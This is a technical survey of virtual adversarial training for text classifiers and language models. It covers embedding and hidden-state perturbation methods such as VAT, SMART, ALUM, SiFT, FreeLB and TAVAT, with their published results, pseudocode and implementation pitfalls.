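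### Keeping the meaning, or keeping to real text

Real substitutions are slow, and replacing a single word can also change the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of "this was a good movie", where a classifier should change its answer if "good" becomes "bad". When they attacked a sentiment classifier, they therefore allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and did not replace words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two replacements fooled the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Changing single characters is less likely to change the correct label, since readers can usually understand a word despite a typo. Human accuracy on news texts fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% after character changes that fooled a classifier.

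The masked language model in VAT-D is a looser filter because it favours words that fit the sentence, even if they change its meaning. Some replacements are harmless, such as "final hurdle" for "last hurdle". Others change facts, such as a musician's birthday (from 4 August to 8 August) or an album's release year (from 1990 to 1989). Replacing several words at once also produces ungrammatical text. Park and colleagues argue that these errors matter little for topic classification, but that tasks involving detailed knowledge would need a better filter.

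Choosing the replacement word adversarially could make the problem worse, because this favors whichever fitting word seems to change the prediction most. In a film review, that may well be the antonym. Training would then teach the model to ignore the word that determines the answer. The same could happen on ANLI, where one word can determine whether a sentence follows from another, but VAT-D improved accuracy there, so the harm was evidently smaller than the benefit.

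Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) perturbed embeddings in *FreeLB* because they saw no reliable way to build label-preserving substitutions without human checks. They also argue that embedding perturbations are strictly stronger than changes to text because they can reach points that no text can. That holds only if the perturbation radius is also large enough to reach the embeddings of substitute words. A radius small enough to preserve the meaning may not reach any other word, just as with one-hot vectors.

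Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow proposed training on perturbed embeddings only to regularise a classifier, not as a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably can't change embeddings directly. An early comparison by Ebrahimi and colleagues supports their caution. Character substitutions fooled an ordinary news classifier on 98.2% of texts. Adversarial training with perturbed character embeddings lowered this to 87.4%, while training on real substitutions lowered it to 69.3% and also gave the lowest error on clean text. The test favoured training on real substitutions because the attack used the same kind of change.

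## Perturbing word embeddings, from recurrent networks to BERT

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow applied VAT to text in 2016, two years before BERT. Their classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text one word at a time and updates a vector summarising the words so far. They first trained the LSTM as a language model on labelled and unlabelled text, then added a small network that turns the final vector into a label.

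### One perturbation for the whole text

The method joins the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector and applies the VAT algorithm to it unchanged, with one power iteration. With $T$ words and $D$ numbers per embedding, this vector has $TD$ entries, and the radius limits the length of the whole perturbation. Reviews in IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, average 239 words, so with 256 numbers per embedding the vector has 61,184 entries on average. The perturbation follows the gradient, so most of it goes to the words that affect the prediction most.

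Embeddings pose a problem that pixels don't, because the model learns them. It could multiply every embedding by 100 and divide the weights that read them by 100. Its predictions would stay the same, but a perturbation of fixed length would have only a hundredth of the effect, and the smoothness penalty would almost vanish. To block this escape, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow normalise the embedding $v_k$ of each word $k$:

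$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j \big(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v)\big)^2$$

Here $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts, and the formula applies to each of the $D$ coordinates separately. Every coordinate then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training texts, however large the learned embeddings become. The embedding of a rare word can still grow long, because a rare word adds little to the variance. Without smoothing, normalisation did not reduce the IMDB error, which was 7.33% with the raw embeddings and 7.39% with the normalised ones.

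The normalisation also makes the radius easier to interpret. A typical normalised embedding on IMDB has a length of $\sqrt{256} = 16$, and a radius of 5 worked well. A perturbation of length 5 spread evenly over 239 words moves each word by 0.32, or 2% of an embedding's length. Even if the whole perturbation fell on one word, it would be too short to turn "good" into "bad". Before smoothing, the two words were about 14 apart, based on a cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.361 and vectors of length 16.

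### What smoothing did for the LSTM

For IMDB, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had 25,000 labelled training reviews, 50,000 unlabelled ones and 25,000 test reviews:

| Perturbation | Reviews it applied to | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.39 |
| Random | Labelled | 7.20 |
| Random | Labelled and unlabelled | 6.78 |
| Adversarial, true label | Labelled | 6.21 |
| Virtual adversarial | Labelled and unlabelled | 5.91 |

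VAT removed a fifth of the errors and roughly matched the best earlier error rate, 5.94%, which came from a more complex network. Adversarial training achieved about 80% of that improvement without using the unlabelled reviews in this stage. However, it began to overfit later in training and eventually overfitted even the task of resisting perturbations, while VAT kept the test loss low.

Random noise on the same reviews achieved only about two fifths of VAT's improvement, perhaps because it is spread over so many dimensions. With two classes, the Hessian of the divergence has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so noise in 61,184 dimensions needs a radius about 247 times VAT's to have the same average effect to second order. For a VAT radius of 5, that is about 1,240, five times the length of the vector holding the entire review. Noise that strong would obscure the text. A larger weight on the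 penalty could have made up for the difference in strength, but the comparison did not test this.

VAT also changed which word embeddings lie close together. "Bad" fell out of the ten nearest neighbours of "good" to 21st, and "good" fell from 4th to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Random noise on the labelled reviews left each word in the other's top ten. The separation after VAT makes sense given its objective, because a short perturbation can reverse the prediction if two words with opposite effects on the label lie close together. "Good" also moved away from the stronger praise "great", from 3rd to 15th nearest neighbour.

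VAT also lowered the error on product reviews (from 6.24% to 5.54%), news topics (from 7.40% to 7.05%) and Wikipedia categories (from 0.90% to 0.76%). But on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short excerpts from film reviews, it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow suspect that the penalty on unlabelled text outweighed the labelled loss, because the labelled sentences were few and short. This is plausible, since each update used 64 labelled sentences and 512 for the penalty. The unlabelled texts were Amazon reviews, and this mismatch may also have contributed. Adversarial training, which didn't use the unlabelled texts, lowered the error to 16.8%, and combining the two methods lowered it to 16.6%.

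All these measurements are of accuracy on ordinary text, which fits the method's stated purpose of regularising a classifier, not defending it.

### SMART: the penalty in fine-tuning

BERT learns from unlabelled text first and needs labelled data only for fine-tuning. The difficulty is to fine-tune its hundred million or more parameters on a task with perhaps a few thousand examples without overfitting. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) used VAT's penalty in *SMART* to limit this overfitting. They applied it only to the labelled examples of each task, so it served purely as a regulariser.

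Their divergence is symmetrised, $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] + \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$. For small perturbations the two terms are equal to second order, so symmetrising does little more than double the penalty's weight. SMART also limits the change in each coordinate instead of the total length. For each text, the published algorithm works as follows:

1. Add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to every coordinate of the embeddings.
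2. Compute the divergence between the clean prediction and the prediction at this point, and backpropagate to the embeddings to get the gradient $g$.
3. Divide $g$ by its largest absolute entry, multiply by the step size $10^{-3}$, and add the result to the noisy embeddings.
4. Project: pull back any coordinate that is now more than $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ from its clean value.
5. Add the divergence at the resulting point to the labelled loss, with a weight of 1, 3 or 5.

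The random start, like VAT's small offset, moves the perturbation away from the point where the gradient is zero. The step that follows is 100 times as large as the radius, so the projection determines most of the result. The coordinate with the largest gradient moves by $10^{-3}$ and one with a tenth of that gradient moves by $10^{-4}$, but the projection brings both back to $10^{-5}$. The random start still matters only where the gradient is below roughly 1% to 3% of the largest.

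A text of 128 tokens with 768 numbers each has 98,304 gradient entries. If these followed a normal distribution, the largest would be about 4.4 standard deviations from zero, and about 96% of the perturbation's coordinates would end at exactly $\pm\epsilon$. Real gradients are probably more uneven, which would lower that share. Still, the perturbation is close to $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, the result of applying the fast gradient sign method to a divergence.

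It is also extremely small, with a Euclidean length of about 0.003 over those 98,304 coordinates. At that length, shifting a logit by 0.3 requires a logit gradient of length 100. FreeLB, which also perturbs embeddings, used radii roughly 50 to 200 times as large (0.15 to 0.6) on the same kind of tasks.

The released code may not match the published settings. A user on GitHub reported that the code adds the scaled gradient to the initial noise and then divides the sum by its largest entry. In that order, the largest coordinate would move by 1 instead of 0.00001, unless a later step shrinks it. This is one user's reading, but it would explain how a published radius that looks negligible could have a measurable effect.

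### Separating smoothness from proximal updates

SMART also uses proximal updates, which penalise changes in the model's predictions over the course of training as well as between nearby inputs. The extra term is the symmetrised divergence between the current model's predictions and those of a model whose parameters are a running average of earlier ones, much as in Mean Teacher. This keeps fine-tuning from moving the model too far in a single update, which helps preserve what it learned in pretraining.

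Jiang and colleagues tested both parts on BERT-base with tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks. MNLI and RTE ask whether one sentence follows from another, QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, SST whether a film review is positive, and MRPC whether two sentences mean the same. The scores are accuracies in percent, except for MRPC, where they are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

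| Training | MNLI | QNLI | SST | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 393,000 | 108,000 | 67,000 | 3,700 | 2,500 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 71.2 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 85.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 71.2 |
| Proximal updates only | 84.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 70.8 |

On MNLI, the smoothness penalty alone achieves 0.9 points of the 1.1-point gain, while proximal updates alone achieve 0.3. On RTE, either method alone produces almost all of the headline 7.7-point gain. Their RTE results differ by 0.4 points, which amounts to a single example because the development set has fewer than 300.

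The RTE gain is therefore poor evidence for smoothness specifically. Two different constraints may both reduce the same overfitting, or the baseline may have been weak. Fine-tuning on RTE is also unstable: when Zhu and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large five times, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. SMART raised RoBERTa-large from 86.6% to 92.0% on the development set, but it scored 87.9% on the hidden test set, slightly below the 88.2% of an ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models. Independent re-runs are therefore more important than usual for a result like this.

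### ALUM: the penalty in pretraining

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALUM, which applies the penalty earlier, while BERT is pretrained to predict hidden words. ALUM drops the proximal term and gives the penalty a weight of 10 in pretraining and 1 in fine-tuning.

A virtual label suits this task well. If the hidden word in "she sat down on the ..." was "chair", "sofa" would have been just as good. Adversarial training with the original word as the label would push the model towards "chair" throughout the neighbourhood of the input. VAT only penalises the model for changing whatever mixture of "chair" and "sofa" it already predicts. Liu and colleagues give the same reason for preferring VAT, and found that pretraining benefited from a larger weight on the penalty.

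They trained BERT-base for a million steps and used the penalty in the second half. Because the penalty makes each step slower, they also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long. After that, all three models received ordinary fine-tuning:

| Pretraining | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 F1 | ANLI test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 84.5 | 76.5 | 47.4 |
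| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 85.0 | 77.8 | 47.8 |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 85.8 | 80.2 | 50.1 |

SQuAD 2.0 consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and some of the questions have no answer. Longer training accounts for over a third of ALUM's gain on MNLI and SQuAD, but much less of its gain on ANLI, the dataset of examples written to fool language models. Further ordinary pretraining improved RoBERTa-large's MNLI score by only 0.1 points, while further pretraining with ALUM raised it from 90.2% to 90.9%.

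This is better evidence for the penalty than SMART's RTE result, because the baseline had equal training time and the improvement appears on large tasks. It doesn't show that the perturbation's direction mattered, because the comparison had no random-noise control. ALUM also uses SMART's radius and step size, and its code is in the same public repository, so the perturbation's real size may be in doubt here too.

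### SiFT: normalised embeddings again

DeBERTa, a successor to BERT from Microsoft, brought back normalising embeddings. He, Liu and colleagues (2020) observed in *DeBERTa* that the lengths of embeddings vary between words and between models, and vary more in models with billions of parameters. With a fixed radius, a perturbation therefore changes short embeddings proportionally more than long ones. For example, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes an embedding of length 1 by 10% and one of length 10 by only 1%. The researchers found that this made training unstable.

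Their remedy, Scale-invariant Fine-Tuning (SiFT), normalises the embeddings and then perturbs the normalised vectors. The 2016 formula rescaled each coordinate over the whole vocabulary, mainly to stop the model from escaping the penalty. SiFT is inspired by layer normalisation, which rescales each vector separately, so it should also even out differences in scale between words. He et al. describe it in a few sentences without a formula. Wang, Kuang and Bharti at New York University had to build their own version from that description. In *SiFT for Improved Generalization*, they report a slight improvement on test data similar to the training data.

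On a 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa model, SiFT raised the average GLUE development score from 91.17 to 91.93. It improved all eight tasks tested, with the largest gain again on RTE, from 93.9% to 96.5%. With SiFT, this model became the first single model to pass the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, scoring 89.9 against 89.8. Pengcheng He and colleagues give no SuperGLUE score without SiFT, so it is unknown how much SiFT contributed, though even a small contribution could have accounted for the 0.1-point margin.

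### Two meanings of "virtual"

The "virtual" in VAT refers to the label, because the model's own prediction is used in place of the correct answer. Some later work uses "virtual" to describe the example instead, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no real text. These later methods can use true labels, in which case they are ordinary adversarial training in embedding space.

Zhu and colleagues call FreeLB's adversarial examples "virtual", but its loss compares the perturbed prediction with the correct label. The method starts from a random perturbation and takes two or three gradient steps to increase the loss. Each backward pass gives the gradient for the perturbation and, with almost no extra computation, the gradient for the parameters. The method averages the parameter gradients from all the steps and makes one update, so the model trains on several perturbations of each text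 instead of only the last. FreeLB does not normalise the embeddings. On the GLUE test set, it raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how smooth the trained models were by taking 2,000 gradient steps to find the largest increase in loss near each text. FreeLB gave the smallest median increase on all three tasks they tested. They consider this consistent with its better accuracy, but smoother models did not always score higher. On MRPC, the RoBERTa-large model without adversarial training was the least smooth but had the best score, 91.7 against 91.2. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, standard adversarial training made the increase in loss about 20 times as large as ordinary fine-tuning did, yet raised the score from 69.9 to 70.8. Better accuracy after training on perturbed embeddings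 therefore need not come from greater smoothness.

Li and Qiu (2021), in *TAVAT*, built on FreeLB and kept its true labels, although the name stands for "Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training". They acknowledge that they use "virtual" slightly differently from Miyato and colleagues. TAVAT makes two changes:

- It scales each token's perturbation by its length relative to the longest one in the text. If three tokens have perturbations of length 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, the factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Tokens that matter more to the loss can therefore move further, within an overall limit.
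- It stores a perturbation for every entry in the vocabulary and uses it as the starting point the next time that token appears, instead of starting at random.

On RTE, BERT-base scored 63.5% at baseline, 70.0% with FreeLB and 74.0% with TAVAT. Adding only the scaling gave 73.0%, and adding only the stored perturbations gave 72.5%. All the BERT-base baseline scores are identical to those of Jiang and colleagues, so both papers probably measured their gains against the same baseline runs. Li and Qiu also added the stored perturbations to BERT's embeddings and then fine-tuned the model without adversarial training. RTE accuracy rose to 72.0%, and even perturbations learned on a different task raised it to 69% or 70%. Since so many different changes add more than five points, the baseline is probably unusually easy to beat.

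The TAVAT abstract reports a rise in the GLUE score from 78.3 to 80.9, which the paper's test results don't support. The 78.3 includes a ninth task that TAVAT's results leave out. Over the other eight, BERT-base averages 80.0, FreeLB 81.2 and TAVAT 81.5, so TAVAT leads FreeLB by about 0.3 points.

The losses sort the methods as follows:

| Method | Target for the perturbed prediction | VAT in the original sense |
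|---|---|---|
| LSTM with VAT (2016) | The model's clean prediction | Yes |
| SMART | The model's clean prediction | Yes, plus proximal updates |
| ALUM | The model's clean prediction | Yes, mainly in pretraining |
| SiFT | The model's clean prediction | Yes, on normalised embeddings |
| FreeLB | True label | No |
| TAVAT | True label | No |

SMART and ALUM still differ from VAT in one detail, as their published formulas let the gradient pass through the clean prediction, which VAT holds fixed.

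SMART beat FreeLB on six of eight GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-large. But SMART also used a proximal term, so this result doesn't show that virtual labels are better than true ones.

### After fine-tuned encoders

These results date from when the standard way to solve a language task was to fine-tune an encoder on it. The gains were already shrinking as the models improved. On MNLI, SMART added 1.1 points to BERT-base and 0.9 to RoBERTa-large, and SiFT added 0.3 to the largest DeBERTa. Better pretraining could also replace these gains. A later DeBERTa by He and colleagues, pretrained instead to detect replaced words, reached 92.0% on MNLI, the same as the largest DeBERTa with SiFT, at about a third of its size.

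Large generative models then removed much of the need for these methods. They can classify a text by following instructions in a prompt, often without fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled examples, and so without the overfitting that SMART and related methods were meant to prevent. SuperGLUE also became much less useful as a benchmark once models had passed the human baseline. When Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, checked Microsoft's DeBERTa code in May 2025, the last change was from September 2023. This is only weak evidence of declining interest, since finished research code may need no changes.

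Researchers continued to perturb embeddings after this use declined, but with the goal of keeping chat models from producing harmful answers. In this method, called continuous adversarial training, the training target is usually a chosen response instead of the model's own prediction.

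## How a perturbation is applied inside a transformer's hidden layers

A 12-layer transformer has 13 sets of hidden states, counting the embeddings. VAT needs only a continuous input and an output distribution, so it can perturb the hidden states after any layer $k$. The layers up to $k$ compute the input, and VAT treats the layers above $k$ as the model.

### Splitting the network

Call the embedding lookup and the first $k$ layers the lower part, and the remaining layers and the output layer the upper part. The lower part turns a text of $T$ tokens into an array $h$ of $T$ hidden states with $D$ numbers each, and the upper part turns $h$ into a prediction $p(y \mid h, \theta)$. The perturbation $r$ has the same shape as $h$:

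$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert r \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid h, \hat\theta) \,\|\, p(y \mid h + r, \hat\theta)\,\big]$$

The earlier derivation carries over with $h$ in place of $x$. The gradient is still zero at $r = 0$, so the search still needs a small random offset and a power iteration. With $k = 0$ this is VAT on embeddings. Here is the penalty in PyTorch-style pseudocode:

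```python
def hidden_vat(lower, upper, tokens, mask, rho, xi=0.01):
    h = lower(tokens, mask)               # hidden states after layer k
    logits = upper(h, mask)               # clean prediction
    p = logits.softmax(-1).detach()       # virtual label, held fixed

    h0 = h.detach()                       # stored copy for the search
    size = length(h0 * mask)              # one number per text
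    d = unit(torch.randn_like(h0) * mask) # random direction
    offset = (xi * size * d).requires_grad_()
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(kl(p, upper(h0 + offset, mask)), offset)
    r = rho * size * unit(g * mask)       # rescale to the radius

    penalty = kl(p, upper(h + r, mask))
    return logits, penalty
```

The mask is 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding. `length` computes the Euclidean length of all the numbers belonging to one text, `unit` divides by that length, and `kl` sums the divergences in the batch. The radius $\epsilon$ is `rho * size`, a fraction of the length of the hidden states. Training adds a multiple of the penalty to the labelled loss, which can reuse the logits from the clean pass.

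The search never reruns the lower part. The perturbation enters after layer $k$, so it can't change $h$, and backpropagation from the divergence to the offset only has to pass through the layers above. The penalty's forward pass starts from the stored $h$ too. Its gradient and that of the labelled loss add up at $h$, so one backward pass through the lower layers serves both. With $L$ layers of equal cost, training takes about

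$$1 + 2\left(1 - \frac{k}{L}\right)$$

times the computation of ordinary training. For 12 layers this is 3 at the embeddings, 2 after layer 6 and 1.5 after layer 9.

The perturbed layer can be fixed or vary during training. *ALICE++* (Pereira, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) draws the layer at random for every batch, up to a maximum chosen on development data. It combines a virtual-label perturbation with one computed from the true label.

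### Setting the radius

A radius that suits the embeddings may be far too small or too large for hidden states in higher layers. In BERT and RoBERTa, each layer ends with layer normalisation, so if the learned scale is near 1, a hidden state of 768 numbers has a Euclidean length of about 28. *ALICE++* keeps SMART's published radius of $10^{-5}$ per coordinate, which would move such a state by at most 0.001% of its length. The actual perturbations may have been larger if the doubts about SMART's released code also apply to *ALICE++*.

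At the other extreme, Pereira, Taya and Kobayashi (2021), in *Multi-Layer Random Perturbation Training for Improving Model Generalization*, added random noise to BERT's hidden states, often with the noise's largest coordinate set to around 2. In their example, noise after the second layer lowered the cosine similarity between "country" and its nearest neighbours by about a fifth. If the noise was unrelated to those neighbours, it was about three quarters as long as the hidden state. Accuracy still improved, and they suggest that hidden layers may be less sensitive to noise than embeddings. But the length of this noise is a poor guide to VAT's radius, because a worst-case perturbation of that length would do far more damage than a random one.

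The pseudocode sets the radius as a fraction of the length of the hidden-state vectors, so one setting can be used for several layers. This can make the radius too large if the states share a large common component. Suppose every state contains the same vector of length 100, and the states for different texts are only about 5 apart. A radius of 10% is then about 10, twice the distance between texts. In that case, it is better to base the radius on the spread of the states around their average than on their length.

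### One radius per text or per token

The pseudocode sets one radius for the whole text, so the perturbation can concentrate on the tokens with the largest gradients. If three tokens have gradients of length 12, 4 and 3, a total radius of 1.3 splits into 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Rescaling each token's gradient separately to length 0.75 also gives a total length of about 1.3, but moves all three tokens equally far.

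With a Euclidean ball over the whole sequence, tokens with larger gradients already receive more of the perturbation, so Li and Qiu's objection that a whole-sequence ball ignores differences between tokens isn't quite right in this case. A more serious risk is that one token receives nearly all of the perturbation. If a sequence has 100 hidden states, each of length 28, their combined Euclidean length is 280, and a radius of 5% is 14, half the length of a single hidden state. A perturbation that large could turn one word's state into something quite different. TAVAT adds a whole-sequence perturbation to its token-level one.

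Rescaling each token's gradient separately also fails after the last layer. BERT's classification head uses only the opening marker's vector, so every other token's gradient there is exactly zero, and rescaling it means dividing zero by zero. Where the gradients are tiny but not zero, separate rescaling still gives a comma as large a perturbation as the word that determines the label.

Padding causes errors that are harder to notice. Texts in a batch have different lengths, so software fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens, and an attention mask stops real tokens from attending to them. If the layers above the perturbation don't receive the mask, noise on the dummy tokens changes the prediction. If the random direction includes dummy tokens, much of its length falls on them. For a text of 20 tokens padded to 128, the real tokens get only about 40% of the intended length. The adversarial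 search still works because it rescales the gradient afterwards, but random perturbation training would run at this reduced radius.

Padding also matters in formulas that depend on the size of the input. *Negative sampling in semi-supervised learning* (2019) divides VAT's random starting vector by the square root of the number of input values, so that the vector isn't longer for larger inputs. On padded text, that number should include only the values from real tokens.

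### How the model can escape the penalty

If the perturbation's radius is fixed, the model can shrink the penalty by enlarging its hidden states. For example, if the layers below the perturbation multiply their states by 10 and the layers above compensate, the second-order penalty falls to a hundredth of its previous value. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow prevented the same problem for word embeddings.

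A model can weaken a fixed-size perturbation by scaling up its hidden states, and layer normalisation prevents this only in some designs. BERT normalises the output of every layer, which fixes the length of the hidden states up to a learned scale. Most recent decoders normalise the input to each attention or feed-forward step, but not the running sum to which every step adds its result. In these decoders, the part of the model below the perturbation can multiply its states by 10, and the layers above can multiply their additions by 10. The normalisation before the output layer then removes the factor of 10, so the unperturbed predictions stay the same while the perturbation becomes ten times smaller relative to the hidden states.

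Using `h0` instead of `h` in the last line of the penalty would stop the penalty's gradient from reaching the lower part. The penalty would then no longer train the lower part to enlarge $h$ directly, but it could still do so indirectly. The upper part can weaken the weights applied to $h$, and the labelled loss then trains the lower part to enlarge $h$ to keep the predictions confident. Stopping the gradient would also prevent the lower part from learning from the penalty to move texts away from the decision boundary. A relative radius seems better because it grows with the hidden states.

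The perturbation can also be applied in the middle of a layer. Pereira, Duh and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Focused Adversarial Training for Robust Temporal Reasoning*, perturbed the normalised output of RoBERTa's attention blocks, which mostly gave better results than perturbing the hidden states. They suspect this is because layer normalisation strongly affects the representation. But RoBERTa's hidden states have also just passed through layer normalisation, so that can't be the whole explanation.

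### Dropout and rounding

VAT's search relies on the divergence being zero at zero perturbation. Dropout breaks this assumption if it switches off different units in the clean and perturbed passes, because the two predictions then differ even when $r = 0$.

If a different dropout mask alone changes the two-class model's prediction from 0.7 to 0.75, the divergence is 0.0064 before any perturbation, compared with about 0.010 for VAT's actual perturbation in the earlier example. The effect on the search is worse. An offset of $10^{-6}$ changed the probability by $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$, so the dropout difference is over 200,000 times as large and determines the gradient almost entirely. With two classes, the gradient still lies along the right line, but with more classes it can point in an entirely different direction. The search then pushes the prediction further in the direction that the dropout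 mask happened to shift it.

All three passes through the upper part therefore need the same dropout masks. A programmer can reset the random number generator before each pass, or switch dropout off in all three and run a separate pass for the labelled loss. The lower part runs only once in the pseudocode, so its masks don't need matching. But the published algorithm by Pereira, Duh and colleagues restarts from the first layer at every search step, so it would need matching masks in the lower part too.

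Rounding also sets a lower limit on the offset here. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. The pseudocode's offset moves a typical coordinate by 1% of its size, which is barely enough to change the stored value. An offset of $10^{-6}$ would be rounded away for most coordinates, leaving a zero gradient that rescaling cannot fix.

### Next-token models

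A decoder predicts a distribution at every position, so the penalty becomes a sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p_t(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, p_t(\cdot \mid h + r)\,\big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the next-token distribution at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 for positions that count toward the penalty and 0 for the rest. Each term uses the actual text up to position $t$, so the penalty compares single next-token predictions. Small differences could still add up when the model generates a long answer and each prediction depends on its own earlier output.

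Because of causal attention, the first hidden state in a text of 100 tokens can influence 100 terms of the sum, while the last can influence only one. A single radius for the whole text therefore tends to concentrate the perturbation on early tokens, even if later ones matter just as much to the next few words. Giving each token its own radius prevents this. For a chat model, another option is to perturb only the prompt and sum only over the positions that predict the answer, so that all the perturbed tokens come before the predicted ones.

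The positions also share one perturbation, though the best direction may differ between them. *VirAAL* (2020) has a smaller version of this problem because it uses one perturbation for two outputs: the purpose of a user's request and the labels of its words. It averages the two divergences and notes that the penalty has no effect when their directions cancel. For small perturbations, complete cancellation is impossible. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the Hessians of the two divergences, and let $d$ be the perturbation. If $(H_1 + H_2)d = 0$, then $d^\top H_1 d + d^\top H_2 d = 0$. Neither term can be negative, so both are zero, which means $d$ would have had no effect on either output separately.

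Positions still compete to some extent. Suppose two positions are sensitive in perpendicular directions, with eigenvalues of 4 and 1. If the perturbation starts with equal components in both directions, one power iteration puts 16/17 of its squared length into the first, and more iterations would put nearly all of it there. The less sensitive position then gets almost no smoothing until training has made the model less sensitive at the other.

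### What a ball around a hidden state contains

Almost none of the points in a ball around a hidden state come from any text. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a limit of 512 positions allow about $10^{2292}$ texts. These produce a finite number of hidden states, which take up none of the ball's volume.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a stronger result for activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a language model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Under mild conditions on the architecture and its random initial weights, the shifted state has zero probability of matching a state that any prompt produces. This holds even when the vector is the difference between the average states of two sets of prompts, as is common in practice. One can choose a vector that reproduces another prompt's state exactly, but the two sequences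 then almost surely differ at the next token.

Even if no prompt produces a given hidden state exactly, one might produce a state so close to it that the model behaves identically. Mishra and colleagues therefore also searched three open models for prompts that matched steered states. They used an algorithm that recovers the prompt from unmodified hidden states, but it found no match for the steered ones, and the nearest candidate prompts didn't reproduce the steered answers. VAT's perturbations differ from token to token and can be much smaller than steering vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how far VAT's perturbed states are from those that real text produces.

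The ball also leaves out many states that do come from text. "I hated this film" and "I could not stand this film" mean the same, but they have different numbers of tokens, so their arrays of hidden states have different shapes and no ball around one contains the other. A one-word substitution keeps the shape, but it changes that word's state and, in an encoder, usually every other state. Whether the new states are within $\epsilon$ of the original ones depends on the lower part.

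That dependence is the main weakness of perturbing hidden states. The penalty makes the upper part insensitive to movements of up to $\epsilon$, but it does not compare the hidden states of two texts. If a typo moves $h$ by $10\epsilon$, even perfect smoothness within the ball provides no protection. The penalty's gradient reaches the lower part and can move $h$ to flatter regions, but the penalty does not reward the lower part for mapping similar texts to similar states. Splitting the model at a higher layer also leaves fewer layers that the penalty constrains directly.

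Training on pairs of real texts avoids this problem. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) takes a request $x$ and an adversarially modified version $x'$ and minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \sum_{t} \big\lVert h_\theta(x')[\ell, t] - h_{\text{init}}(x)[\ell, t] \big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the trained model's hidden state on the modified request, and the second is the original model's state on the clean request, held fixed. The sum runs over all layers, so it constrains the lower part of the model directly. It covers only the token positions at the end that the two prompts share, so the prompts can differ in length. Every state comes from a real text, but training covers only the kinds of modification in the pairs, whereas VAT's search needs no examples of what might change.

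### Perturbing attention scores

A perturbation can also change the weight each word gets instead of the word's vector. *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2022) does this in a recurrent network with a single attention step. The network computes one score per word, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the classifier uses the weighted average of the hidden states. Attention VAT adds the perturbation to the scores before softmax, so the weights still sum to one. The perturbation has one number per word, or only 171 for an average IMDB review in the paper's version of the dataset.

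A variant, Attention iVAT, builds each word's perturbation from the differences between its score and those of the other words, rescaled to length 1. The rescaling makes small differences count as much as large ones, which should help when the network hasn't yet worked out which words matter. Kitada and Iyatomi compared both with VAT on word embeddings, using the same unlabelled text:

| Training | SST | IMDB | AG News | CNN | SNLI | MultiNLI |
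|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 88.8 | 95.3 | 56.3 | 73.5 | 56.6 |
| VAT on embeddings | 83.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 | 63.7 | 77.4 | 60.4 |
| Attention VAT | 83.2 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 64.9 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| Attention iVAT | 83.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 65.1 | 78.1 | 61.2 |

The scores are F1 or accuracy in percent. CNN is a question-answering task on news articles, and in SNLI and MultiNLI the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Attention VAT, which perturbs the attention scores, beat VAT on embeddings on all six datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Either method beat ordinary training by up to 9 points, so most of the benefit came from applying VAT to extra text. Choosing unlabelled sentences similar to the labelled ones made almost no difference to accuracy.

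The effect on the attention weights was clearer. Kitada and Iyatomi measured how well the weights agreed with each word's importance according to the gradient. On SST, the correlation was 0.85 with ordinary training, 0.78 with VAT on embeddings and 0.90 with Attention VAT. The weights also agreed better with the passages people had marked as reasons for a film review's label. Agreement remained poor, however, with a word-level F1 of 0.126, compared with 0.097 for ordinary training.

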